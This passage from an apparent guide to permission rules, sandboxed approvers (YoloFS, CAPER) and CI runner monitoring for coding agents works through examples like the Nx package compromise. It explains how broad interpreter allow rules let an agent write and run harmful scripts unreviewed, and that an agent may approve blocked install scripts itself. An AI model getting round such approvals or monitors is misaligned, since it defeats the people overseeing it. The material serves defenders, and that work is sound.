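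Anthropic calls interpreter rules "essentially equivalent" to allowing any shell command. A rule for `python *` approves in advance any code given to Python, including scripts that don't exist yet. In auto mode, the agent can edit files inside the project without a classifier check, so if the interpreter rule stayed active, the agent could write a harmful script and run it with no review at either step.

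For this reason, Claude Code suspends such rules when a user enters auto mode. According to Anthropic, the suspended rules cover blanket shell access, interpreters with wildcards and the commands that package managers use to run scripts. Otherwise, the commands most capable of causing damage would bypass the classifier. Anthropic chose which rules to suspend based on the ones people use, and it admits that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". A company's own deployment tool might run arbitrary code just as Python does, and Anthropic would not know to include it. The company should look for such tools and remove any broad rules for them.

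The suspended rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. A user who switches to manual mode to control a delicate task more closely may therefore have less control than expected. Deleting the rules prevents this, and Claude Code's setup command for auto mode offers to remove some of them from the user's own settings.

Narrow allow rules remain active in auto mode, and commands that match them skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that such a rule can still let a destructive argument through, such as a script path or option that the rule's author didn't anticipate. An administrator can turn on `classifyAllShell`, which suspends the shell allow rules and sends nearly every shell command to the classifier. Each command then takes longer, and the benefit depends on the classifier's accuracy.

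### One test command, three rules

Suppose that Dana's agent writes its test command in a longer form, `python3 -m pytest test_dates.py`, which runs the same tests. Dana uses Claude Code in manual mode and wants to stop approving the command. She could write any of these rules:

- **Broad:** `Bash(python3 *)`
- **Medium:** `Bash(python3 -m pytest *)`
- **Narrow:** `Bash(python3 -m pytest test_dates.py)`

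Assuming she has no other allow rules, they cover the following launches:

| Launch | Broad | Medium | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: the date tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless: the date tests with more detailed output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmless: another test file in the project | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmless: a Python script that summarises the results | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful: a planted Python script that uploads Dana's key | Yes | No | No |
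| Harmful: a tampered package, installed through Python | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful: a test file from outside the project containing harmful code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful: the date tests, after someone adds harmful code to the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful: the date tests joined to a separate curl upload | No | No | No |

The medium rule is better than the broad one, which avoids only one more kind of harmless prompt but also allows the planted script and the tampered package. If the summary script runs often, Dana can give it its own rule.

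Choosing between the medium and narrow rules is harder. An agent fixing a bug will run tests with different options and files, so the narrow rule would prompt Dana for many of those runs. She would probably approve them without much thought, as most users do, so the narrow rule might stop few harmful runs that the medium rule would allow. The medium rule is better if the tests run in a sandbox without access to her keys or the network, because the sandbox also limits the damage a harmful test file from elsewhere can do.

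The three rules don't help when the command stays the same but the code it runs changes. None of them allows the curl upload, because Claude Code splits the line in two and no rule covers the second part. If the test file started curl, the agent's rules would not apply, and the defender would need the endpoint monitor to catch it.

In Codex, an allow rule also lets a matching command run *outside* the sandbox without a prompt. If Dana's tests work inside the sandbox, she may not need a rule, and adding one would remove the protection that makes the medium rule reasonable.

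### Owner, reason, scope and expiry

Allow rules tend to outlast the work they were written for. Six months later, often nobody remembers why a rule exists, and removing it feels riskier than keeping it. Every rule should therefore have a stated reason, a scope, an expiry date and an owner who can answer questions about it.

Codex's rule format has a field for the reason. It also accepts examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and checks them when it loads the file. The owner and expiry date can go in a comment. Suppose that Dana's tests need a local database that the sandbox blocks. Her rule might look like this:

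```
# Owner: Dana. Expires: 2027-01-15.
# Scope: the dates project only.
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["python3", "-m", "pytest"],
    decision = "allow",
    justification = "Tests need the local test database",
    match = ["python3 -m pytest test_dates.py"],
    not_match = [
        "python3 summarise.py",
        "python3 -m pip install example-dates",
    ],
)
```

The comment has no effect on Codex. To limit the rule to one project, Dana has to put the file in that project's `.codex/rules/` folder, which Codex reads only if she has marked the project's settings as trusted. To enforce the date, someone needs a scheduled check that lists expired rules and notifies their owners.

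The defender should also try a rule in log-only mode before it takes effect. The existing prompts or alerts continue, and a log records each launch the new rule would have allowed. NIST similarly recommended in 2015 that organisations test application control in a monitoring mode first. OpenAI provides a command, `codex execpolicy check`, that reports how a set of rules would treat a given command without running it. A defender can use it to test a rule against several weeks of commands from the agent's log in a few minutes. In Claude Code, an administrator can add a *hook*, a script that runs before each tool call, and have it record matches without approving anything.

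The trial should cover a full cycle of the team's work, including a release if releases use different commands. For each match, the defender should check both the command and the processes launched under it. The rule isn't ready if a test run starts a program that nobody can explain.

A trial like this can show that a rule would have removed, say, 200 prompts, but it is much worse at showing whether the rule would allow an attack, because a few weeks of records may not include one. The defender should therefore add some harmful examples, such as the ones in Dana's table, and check which of them the rule would allow. When the rule reaches its expiry date, its owner can repeat the trial with recent records and delete the rule if no harmless automation still needs it.

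## Checking the code behind an approved command

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out old build output and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. Make is a build tool that follows instructions in a project's Makefile, and `clean` names one set of those instructions. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two projects where an agent proposes this command. In one, `clean` deletes `build/`, which make can recreate. In the other, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the project's history.

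An allow rule checks only the name of the code that a command runs, so even the narrowest rule treats the two projects alike. Likewise, Dana's narrow rule would still allow her date tests after someone added harmful code to them. The same applies to `npm test`, `./deploy.sh` and any other command that runs code stored elsewhere.

People who read every prompt have the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter on command text missed what the command would do, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. People mostly report things that went wrong, so these counts don't show how often such commands do harm.

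### Tying approval to a reviewed version

One remedy is to approve the command together with the code it runs. The defender reads the Makefile and stores its hash with the allow rule. Before each run, a check recomputes the hash and lets the command run without a prompt if it matches. Otherwise, someone reviews the change and either stores the new hash or refuses the command. In Claude Code, an administrator could put this check in a hook.

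The difficult part is choosing which files to include, because a Makefile often calls scripts that call other scripts:

| Stored with the approval | When the user sees a prompt again | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | Any change to the Makefile |
| Hash of the Makefile | After a change to the Makefile | A change to a script it calls |
| Hashes of the Makefile and its scripts | After a change to any of them | A change to a program missing from the list |
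| Project revision | After every commit | Uncommitted edits, unless the check looks for them too |

The third option is usually a good compromise for builds, because build files change much less often than source code and the developer sees few extra prompts. It works badly for Dana's tests, because the agent keeps changing the code they run. A sandbox is better protection for those tests.

A matching hash shows only that the code hasn't changed since someone reviewed it. If the reviewer skimmed the code, or if it is a compiled program that nobody can easily read, the match is little evidence that the code is safe. Like saved approvals, the hashes also need to be stored where the agent can't change them.

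### Install scripts, one package at a time

JavaScript package managers now have this kind of approval built in. A package can include *install scripts*, which the package manager runs during installation. For years npm, the standard package manager, ran them for every package a project used, including the dependencies of its dependencies. According to *npm's defaults are bad* (2026), very few packages need them, mostly to compile C or C++ code.

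npm 12, released in July 2026, blocks these scripts unless the project allows them, as described in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The block includes compilation that npm would otherwise start by itself. Under the same defaults, npm also refuses dependencies that come directly from a git repository or a web address. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm writes approvals to `package.json`, which the team should commit with its code. A reviewer can then see a new dependency and the permission to run its script in the same change.

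By default, npm ties each approval to the exact version the developer reviewed. After an update, npm skips the script until someone approves the new version. Developers can instead save the approval under the package's name alone, which covers all future versions. Denials always cover every version, and a later bulk approval doesn't override them.

pnpm, another widely used package manager, began blocking install scripts by default in version 10. Its current defaults, documented in pnpm's *Build Settings*, are stricter than npm's in one respect. If a package has a script that nobody has reviewed, npm skips it and lists the package at the end, while pnpm makes the whole installation fail. A developer can approve a package by name or by exact version. For packages from git, the choice is between one commit and every commit in a repository.

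Both designs rely on a person to make the decision. An agent will probably try to fix a failed installation, and the quickest fix may be to approve the script. npm has a command that approves all waiting packages at once. pnpm has a setting that allows nearly every script from every package, now and in future, and its documentation warns against using it casually. A defender should add an ask rule for the approval commands and require a person to review changes to the files that hold the approvals.

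A short delay before installing new releases helps too. By default, pnpm 11 only installs releases that are at least a day old. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days, except for security updates.

### The Nx compromise

On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, describes an install script that searched the user's machine for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools it found there, such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. The malicious versions were available for about four hours according to that account, or just over five according to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025).

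Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, ran one of these versions in a monitored build job. The launch records showed `npm install` starting Node.js with a script from the package. That script then started several other programs, including one that prints the user's GitHub token. On a laptop with a coding agent installed, a simplified record might look like this:

```
npm install
└── node [install script from the nx package]
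    ├── gh [prints the user's GitHub token]
    └── coding-agent [permission prompts off]
```

Here an agent runs beneath the installer, the reverse of the order in Dana's process trees. Package installations have little reason to start a coding agent, so a rule that detects an agent beneath an installer should raise few false alarms. Any exception for processes beneath an agent should not apply when the agent itself descends from a package installer, or it would cover this case too.

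Under today's npm and pnpm defaults, the malicious versions would have counted as unreviewed and their install scripts would not have run, unless the project had approved Nx by name. Approving a package by name avoids a review at each update, but in this case it would have let the scripts steal the developer's credentials. pnpm's documentation now uses Nx as its example of approval by version, and the version it denies, 21.6.0, is one of the malicious releases. Waiting one day before installing new releases would probably also have prevented the theft.

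Some developers were affected without installing Nx themselves. Kurmi reports that the Nx extension for a popular code editor checked the Nx version by running a command that fetched the latest package. Most people would have approved this version check without hesitation.

Controls on install scripts also don't apply when a project's own code later loads the package, and the npm and pnpm settings don't affect Dana's `pip install`. For these cases, the defender needs a check that works with any command.

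### Running the command in a disposable copy

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files. The agent's changes go into a staging area, leaving the original files unchanged. After each command, the agent gets a list of changed files and can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and keeps or discards them. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

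With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks where a command had a hidden harmful side effect. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them in the staging area. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had fewer prompts to answer.

This makes mistakes much easier to undo, but the agent that chose the command is also the first to judge its effects. If the agent misses a problem, the user has to spot it when reviewing the whole session.

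### How CAPER works

Wu and colleagues put a separate approver between the command and its result. Their system, CAPER, handles each shell command as follows:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container where the agent works. The container has no network access and has limits on memory and the number of processes.
2. It runs the command there under `strace`, a Linux tool that records the system calls of a program and its child processes. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
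3. It reduces the recording to a short *effects report*.
4. A language model reads the report along with the user's request, the conversation so far and the command. It decides whether to allow or block the command and gives a reason.
5. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try a safer approach.

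An allowed command runs only once, because the trial run becomes the real one. Each later use of the same command gets its own check, so there is no stored approval to go out of date.

The third step is needed because a raw recording is long and mostly irrelevant. Programs open dozens of system files just to start. CAPER removes this routine activity and keeps lasting file changes, connection attempts and text shown to the user. For small text files, the report includes the lines that changed. For output and connection attempts, it lists the files the same process had read beforehand. It also records any read of a password file or private key, even if nothing else happened, but leaves out the secret values. On SABER, the first of two benchmarks in the CAPER study, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw recording.

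In one test, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and whose name suggests a dependency check. The effects report showed that the script read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and then tried to connect to outside addresses. The sandbox stopped the connections, and the approver blocked the command because a dependency check had no need for either action.

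Some of the text in a report comes from the project's files and could contain planted instructions. The approver's own instructions therefore tell it to treat everything in the report as evidence, not as instructions. They also tell it that a lack of network activity doesn't prove a command is safe.

### Two tests of CAPER

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 716 tasks in which an agent works on a realistic project that contains some danger. Some projects have malicious instructions in their files. Others offer a risky shortcut, or contain a warning that the requested action would be unsafe there, such as a sign that a database is in live use. Hu and colleagues use fixed rules and a language model to judge what the agent did to the project.

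Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell. With CAPER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems and 19.7% with no approval. These rates exclude tasks that lacked a final verdict under any of the systems. They also changed SABER's scoring rules after finding that the original rules counted some harmless commands as harmful. The change could have favoured their own system, but CAPER also had the lowest rate under the original rules, at 9.0% against 16.0% to 23.4%.

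A low harm rate isn't enough to show that an approver works, since one that blocked every command would have a harm rate of zero. For their second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, Wu and colleagues gave every dangerous task a *harmless twin*. They started from 13 small projects in the YoloFS test collection. In each dangerous task, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The twin is identical except that its tool does only the requested job. The harmful code is in a script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program. The benchmark has 102 pairs of tasks.

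An approver that sees only the request and command has no basis for treating the two versions differently. Its results show how suspicious it is, but not whether it can recognise the danger. The main results were:

| Approval system | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| TS-Guard, a model that scores commands for risk | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
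| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | n/a |
| CAPER as a Claude Code hook | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

All of these used the same model as the agent. TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands on YoloFS-Ext, but it blocked harmful commands and their twins at the same rate, 8.8%. Its blocks would have interrupted the developer often and provided little protection.

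The comparison with auto mode is the most useful one for defenders, because the hook ran in the same program with the same agent and approver models. Replacing the built-in classifier with CAPER reduced harm on YoloFS-Ext from 62.7% to 6.9%.

The comparison with YoloFS is less fair. Wu and colleagues reimplemented the part that shows changes to the agent, but their version blocked nothing, so users could not refuse access to a secret. They also scored the files before the final human review, when a careful user might have rejected some of the damage they counted.

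Wu and colleagues also ran CAPER's approver without the effects report. Harm on YoloFS-Ext rose to 17.6%. The approver still stopped many harmful commands, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model read the code and predicted its effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. CAPER's reduction in false alarms therefore came from observing the effects.

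More context didn't always help. When the approver saw only the command and the effects report, without the user's request or the conversation, harm was just 1.0% and the approver blocked no twins. Because the request asks the agent to run the tool, seeing it may have made the approver more willing to accept everything the tool did. This result probably wouldn't hold for ordinary work, where the request is often what makes a deletion acceptable.

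The results also depend on the approver model. With a weaker model, adding the effects report reduced the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A team that switches to a cheaper model might notice the drop in false alarms and miss the rise in harm.

### Delays and limits

The median approval on SABER took 3.2 seconds, and 5% took longer than 6.4 seconds. The sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. With about ten approvals per task, the total wait is a little over half a minute. But the median command ran for only 81 milliseconds, so these figures are a poor guide to how CAPER would perform with large builds or very large projects.

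CAPER also interrupts more often than one would expect from the 1.0% figure. On SABER, it blocked 23.7% of all commands and at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. The share of tasks the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with CAPER, while the share it safely declined or paused rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Every SABER task contains some danger, so many of these blocks may have been correct. However, SABER has no harmless twins, so its results don't show how many blocks were mistaken.

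Having no network is a serious restriction. Dana's `pip install` would fail in CAPER's test container because it couldn't download the library. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to approved addresses such as package registries, since a rollback would remove anything downloaded from them. However, a rollback can't recall data that has already been sent out. For other traffic, they propose a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder response. They didn't test either arrangement with real services, and SABER's network services are simulated too.

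Each system ran each task once. CAPER's 7.8% on YoloFS-Ext has a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.7%, so the small difference from the hook's 6.9% doesn't show which version is safer. The gap between CAPER and the existing systems is much too large to be due to chance.

More importantly, Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext themselves, and all its hidden harms delete or overwrite a file, changes that CAPER's report is particularly good at showing. The benchmark doesn't include attackers who know about CAPER, or code that behaves differently at another time or on another machine. The trial run can't show what the code will do on another machine, so a defender should keep the endpoint monitor active wherever the code runs next, including on CI runners.

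## Monitoring build jobs against their own history

Dana's project also runs its tests on a CI runner each time someone pushes code. This job mostly repeats its previous run, whereas the commands on her laptop depend on what she asks for that day. A defender can therefore record the job's normal activity as a *baseline* and focus on departures from it.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, reads a job's steps from a *workflow* file stored with the code. The steps stay the same until someone edits that file. GitHub normally starts a new virtual machine for each job and deletes it afterwards, so nothing from earlier work is still running. It also records who or what triggered the run. After a few weeks, a constructed baseline for Dana's job might look like this:

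| Step | Programs launched | Hosts contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the code | node, git | github.com |
| Install libraries | bash, python3, gcc | pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org |
| Run the tests | bash, python3 | none |

If a tampered package started curl during the install and sent a key to `files.example.net`, both the program and the host would be new for the build job. On the laptop, where the agent may use curl several times a day, only the host would be new.

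The trigger is useful evidence only if few people can cause it. A workflow runs from the file in the commit that triggered it, so an attacker with access to the repository could change the steps and start the job with the same commit. In June, GitHub (2026) released a preview of rules that limit who can start workflows and which events can start them. A company could, for example, let only maintainers start a release manually. GitHub's March plan also included an evaluate mode, which lists the runs a rule would block, without blocking them.

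### An agent among the steps

Teams can now put a coding agent inside such a job. GitHub made its own tool for this generally available on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). A maintainer describes a task in plain English, such as sorting new issues or finding out why a build failed, and the tool turns the description into a standard workflow file.

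The resulting file is as stable as any other, but one of its steps runs an agent that chooses its commands after reading the issue or the error message. The repeated AgentSpy runs showed that those commands can differ even when the task stays the same. A baseline of process launches works poorly when commands vary in this way.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the defender learns a baseline from 20 runs, and the agent has ten harmless programs that it uses independently of each other, each in 5% of runs. The chance that a given program appears in none of the 20 runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so three or four of the ten will probably be missing from the baseline. The next run then has about a one in six chance of raising a false alert. Learning from 100 runs would nearly eliminate these false alerts, but the job would have no working baseline in the meantime, and an attack would have more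 time to become part of the baseline.

It is better to give the agent its own job, without the credentials for publishing a release. The ordinary build and release jobs can then keep a strict baseline. For the agent's job, a fixed limit on what it can reach is more useful than a history of what it has launched. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* (2026), for example, restricts the job's web traffic to a list of approved domains.

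### Elastic's rule for runner processes

Elastic's *Execution via GitHub Actions Runner* documents a detection rule that needs no history. The rule is meant for self-hosted runners, which are machines a company supplies itself and can install an endpoint monitor on.

The rule first checks the parent of each new process. The parent must be either `Runner.Worker`, which carries out a job on the runner, or a shell whose arguments mention `entrypoint.sh`, a runner script that some installations use to start the steps. The new program must then either be in a temporary folder or similar location, or have a name on a list of about 80. The list includes download tools, shells, interpreters, encoders, remote-access programs and the command-line tools of the big cloud providers. It also includes `grep`, `cat`, `rm` and `tar`, which ordinary build scripts use constantly.

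Elastic gives the rule medium severity, a risk score of 47 and the tag "Noise: High". The tag is easy to believe. When a step consists of shell commands, GitHub's runner saves them to a temporary script and starts bash to run it, and bash is on the list. With the tampered package, Dana's install step would look like this:

```
Runner.Worker
└── bash [temporary script for the install step]     alert
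    └── python3 pip install example-dates
        ├── gcc -c dates.c
        └── curl [sends a key to files.example.net]
```

The rule raises one alert, on bash, and would raise the same alert for a clean install. It doesn't match curl because it checks only a process's immediate parent, and curl's parent is Python. The alert therefore shows only that a step ran, and someone has to check all the processes beneath it to find out whether anything was wrong.

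Elastic's investigation guide includes comparing the command with the authorised workflow step, checking who started the run, and looking for unexpected connections and reads of sensitive files. Its response steps begin with isolating the machine from the network. This rule raises so many false alarms that automatic isolation would stop a lot of legitimate builds, so a defender should isolate the machine only after a person has confirmed the problem.

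Elastic's listed false positives are authorised workflows that use search, encoding, remote-access or infrastructure tools to build, test or deploy. If there are too many, it suggests excluding specific workflows. Excluding all bash processes launched directly by `Runner.Worker` would remove most of the false positives, but it would also remove the alerts for every step written as shell commands. The script's path can't be used to identify the step either, because the script is a temporary file that gets a new name each time.

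A defender could instead exclude bash when the working directory belongs to Dana's project and add a second rule for that project. The second rule would use the full process ancestry to alert on any program beneath `Runner.Worker` that isn't in the job's baseline, so it would ignore the compiler and report curl.

### What Harden-Runner records

An endpoint monitor doesn't normally identify which step of a job produced an event. Harden-Runner is a monitor designed for runners, made by StepSecurity, the company that ran the malicious Nx release in a monitored job. According to StepSecurity's *Harden-Runner*, the tool links every event to the step that produced it and records each process's path, arguments, working directory, process ID and parent process ID. It doesn't collect file contents or the values of environment variables. Process events are available only on the paid Enterprise tier.

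Harden-Runner's baseline covers outbound connections, not process launches. Each job has its own baseline, according to Sharma (2025) in *How StepSecurity Harden Runner Detected Unexpected Microsoft Defender Installation*. According to StepSecurity's *Detections*, Harden-Runner raises an anomaly alert when a workflow contacts a destination that is new or unusual for it, but only once the baseline is stable. A lack of alerts from a new job is therefore not evidence that the job is clean.

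This detects the curl upload in Dana's install step because `files.example.net` is new. It would miss a tampered package that only altered the compiled library and didn't contact a new host. Harden-Runner partly addresses this with a separate detection that reports changes to the project's source files during a build. Such changes are suspicious in an ordinary job but are often the purpose of an agent's job, so a team that switches this detection off for the agent should keep it on for the build that produces the release.

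In *audit* mode, Harden-Runner records connections and raises alerts. In *block* mode, it refuses any destination that isn't on the job's allowlist. It can suggest an allowlist based on the current run and earlier ones. In both modes, it also blocks a list of addresses that StepSecurity has linked to attacks, even if a team's allowlist includes them.

For process launches, Harden-Runner uses fixed patterns instead of a baseline. A team can have it end the job automatically when it detects any of these:

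- A process reads the memory of `Runner.Worker`, which holds the job's secrets in readable form.
- A shell is connected to another machine in a way that would let someone there type commands (a *reverse shell*).
- A container starts with enough privileges to take control of the runner.

StepSecurity considers all of them reliable, though *Detections* gives no measured error rates. The case is strongest for the first pattern, because legitimate workflows have no reason to read that memory. The container pattern seems more likely to flag legitimate builds, because it includes starting a container directly through the container service's local socket, as some build tools do. A defender should run this pattern's detection without automatic termination for a few weeks and see which jobs it would have stopped. Harden-Runner detects these process patterns only on Linux, so a team that also builds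 on macOS or Windows needs other monitoring there.

### A compromised action, March 2025

Workflows often use *actions*, ready-made steps published by other people. In March 2025, one called `tj-actions/changed-files` turned out to be compromised. Sharma reports that Harden-Runner detected the compromise through a call to `gist.githubusercontent.com`, which wasn't part of the action's normal behaviour.

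GitHub owns the domain, so a filter based on domain ownership would probably have let the call through. So would a rule allowing every domain GitHub runs, which is tempting to write because every job contacts GitHub anyway. The call stood out only because these jobs had never contacted that host before.

The workflow file would not have helped, because it usually refers to an action by a tag such as `v4`, and whoever controls the action can move the tag to different code. GitHub (2026) points out that a moved tag can bring malicious code into a workflow without any change to the repository that uses it, so a reviewer comparing two versions of the project would find no sign of it.

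Two of Harden-Runner's fixed checks now cover techniques from this attack. One detects the pattern used to read the memory of `Runner.Worker`. The other reports an action whose code comes from a commit outside the main line of its repository. StepSecurity warns that some legitimate projects also trigger the second check, because they prepare each release on a temporary branch that they then delete.

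### Microsoft Defender on the wrong machines, summer 2025

From 15 July 2025, Harden-Runner raised the same kind of alert in many unrelated projects. A program called `wdavdaemon` was contacting several Microsoft addresses from GitHub's own Ubuntu runners. The program is part of Microsoft Defender, a security product that none of the jobs had installed. GitHub Support confirmed that some virtual machines had received Defender by mistake. The problem continued until about mid-August.

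The alerts were correct in that nobody had approved the program, so its launches were unexpected and unauthorised. But the launches weren't malicious, so every alert was a false positive for someone looking for attacks. In jobs using block mode, Harden-Runner also blocked the connections.

Both cases began with a new destination, so the alert alone couldn't separate them. A defender can learn more from what the affected jobs have in common. If they all use one action, the defender should suspect the action, but if they share only the runner image, the image is the likelier cause. The number of affected projects doesn't help much, because a popular action can affect as many projects as a faulty machine image. Process ancestry also helps, because a program that came with the image will usually start outside `Runner.Worker`, while a compromised action runs beneath it.

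During a month of such alerts, many teams would want an exception. Allowing all of `microsoft.com` would stop the alerts, but any program in the job could then contact any service on that domain. A narrower exception would allow only the Defender program, identified by its signature and path, to contact the addresses it had used. This exception should have expired in August, when it was no longer needed.

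StepSecurity reduces this kind of noise by sending one notification per event for a whole organisation. The recipient should still open the full list of detections, because the job that triggered the notification may not be the affected job with the most valuable credentials.

### How a baseline goes wrong

New dependencies are the most common reason for a legitimate job's behavior to change. A library that needs compiling makes the job launch gcc, and one that downloads a data file makes it contact a new host. The defender can usually trace this new behavior to the proposed change that added the library. If a job without secrets tests proposed changes, the new launches will appear there before they appear in the main build.

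Updates to the runner image are harder to explain because nothing in the project has changed. GitHub's *Docker and Docker Compose version upgrades on hosted runners* announced new versions of both tools on nearly all Windows and Ubuntu images for 9 February 2026. An update like this gives the programs new file hashes and may change which helper programs they start. If the baseline identifies programs by hash, every job that uses these tools will differ from it on the same day. If the image version is stored with each run, the security team can review those alerts as a group. The team should still check what the new versions do, because approving everything that arrives with an image would also have approved Defender.

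A release job may run only four times a year. If a baseline takes ten runs to settle, this job's would take two and a half years, and until then the job with the most powerful credentials would have the weakest monitoring. The defender should therefore write its list of permitted programs and hosts by hand from the workflow file. The team can also rehearse the release weekly against a test registry, using credentials that can't publish anything real.

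A baseline can also be too coarse. Dana's install step contacts `pypi.org` every time, so a baseline for the whole job treats that host as normal during the tests too, even though the tests don't need the network. Putting installation and tests in separate jobs gives each its own baseline.

The same problem applies to hosts that serve many purposes. The Nx attackers uploaded stolen data to GitHub, which most jobs on GitHub Actions contact in every run. On Linux, Harden-Runner can record the method and path of each web request as well as the host, so it can show that a job that normally reads from GitHub has started creating repositories. It also uses these records to suggest the smallest set of permissions the job's GitHub token needs. Using only those permissions limits the damage if nobody notices the requests in time.

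The most serious problem is an attack already present during the learning period. The baseline then includes the attacker's program or host, and the defender gets an alert only if the attack changes or stops. For example, StepSecurity's separate monitoring of access tokens, by default, accepts every country from which someone uses a token in the first seven days as normal for that token. If a thief were already using the token that week, the thief's country would become part of the baseline.

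A longer learning period doesn't solve this, so someone has to read the learned list and find a reason for each entry before anyone relies on it. Dana's job has a handful of programs and three hosts, so the review takes a few minutes. An agent's job might have hundreds of entries, which is another reason to give it a short fixed allowlist.

Some baselines keep updating after the initial learning period. StepSecurity's usage baseline for tokens is a weighted average in which the latest active hour counts for 30%, so normal growth doesn't cause alerts indefinitely. But the average also moves towards any recent activity, legitimate or malicious, so the defender should keep a dated copy of the last reviewed baseline and compare current activity with that too.

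### Approving a change to the baseline

Suppose Dana's job launches a program called `cmake` for the first time, during the install step, and contacts a new download host. The defender could handle the alert as follows:

1. **Save the evidence.** Copy the launch records, the network records and the workflow file to storage that the job can't change. Attackers sometimes delete a run or its branch afterwards, and StepSecurity treats this as a strong sign of an attempted theft of secrets.
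2. **Locate the launch.** Find the step, the process ancestry and the full arguments. In this case, cmake is a build tool and sits beneath pip.
3. **Compare the run with the last normal one.** Check the project's code, the exact versions of its dependencies and actions, the runner image, and who or what triggered the run.
4. **Find the change that explains the launch.** If Dana added a library that needs cmake, its installation instructions should mention this. If neither the project nor the image has changed, suspect a moved tag or a compromised dependency.
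5. **Repeat the run without secrets.** Use the same versions on a fresh runner, and check what cmake starts and which hosts it contacts.
6. **Have a second person approve a narrow entry.** It should name the job, the step, the program, its parent and the host, and have an owner, a reason and an expiry date.
7. **Watch the next few runs.** Keep alerts on for anything new beneath cmake, and delete any old entries that the change has made unnecessary.

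If the defender finds no explanation in the fourth step and the job had access to secrets, they should replace those secrets immediately, then continue investigating.

The third step is much easier when the exact versions are recorded. On 14 October, GitHub released a preview of *lockfiles* for workflows, which keep each run on the commits the team locked. A moved tag then has no effect until someone updates the lockfile. Locking doesn't show that the code is safe, so GitHub advises teams to review dependencies before locking them.

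The baseline also has to be stored where changes to the code it describes cannot alter it. If the workflow file contains the list of permitted hosts, one proposed change can add a harmful step and the host it needs, and a hurried reviewer may approve both. Harden-Runner can keep the list in a central store instead, which an agent that repairs failed builds should not be able to edit.

### What GitHub has released

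In March 2026, GitHub announced plans to include much of this monitoring in its build service. The Actions Data Stream would send near real-time records of workflow runs, jobs and the actions they use to a company's own storage. GitHub aimed to release a public preview within three to six months. It also planned a firewall for outbound connections from its runners, with a public preview due in six to nine months.

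GitHub's firewall would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker with full control of that machine could not alter it. Harden-Runner's software runs on the runner itself, so it needs a separate check for tampering. The monitoring mode of GitHub's firewall would link each request to the run, job, step and command that made it, and the enforcement mode would block everything the company hadn't permitted.

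By 28 July, GitHub had the firewall in a technical preview that logged outbound traffic. In its post, GitHub described blocking as future work and did not include the Data Stream in its list of recent changes. Teams that want to block connections from GitHub's runners shouldn't rely on the preview. They can use a product such as Harden-Runner, or run sensitive jobs on their own machines behind their own firewall.

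Two other firewalls are easy to confuse with this one. The Agentic Workflow Firewall applies to GitHub's agent workflows. The package firewall checks packages as runners and coding agents download them. GitHub (2026) released it in public preview on 20 October for Enterprise Cloud customers. It can hold back new releases for a set period and look for known malware. It might have stopped the tampered library before Dana's job installed it, but it isn't designed to stop curl from sending a key to an unrelated host.

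Records of individual process launches are further away, since GitHub lists process-level visibility on its runners as a future goal without a date. Until then, its network logs may show which command opened a connection, but not the many launches that never use the network. The table for Dana's job would have its third column but lack most of its second.

### Blocked commands with nobody present

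On a laptop, an agent that reaches an ask rule can wait for Dana to answer. In a CI job, usually nobody can answer, so the job has to treat the prompt as a refusal or it will wait until it times out. Approving the command automatically would make the rule useless in jobs that nobody is watching.

Harden-Runner can block a connection or end the job. If it blocks a connection in an ordinary build, the program making it usually reports a network error and exits with a non-zero status. By default, the step then fails and GitHub skips most of the remaining steps, so someone sees the failed build and looks for the cause.

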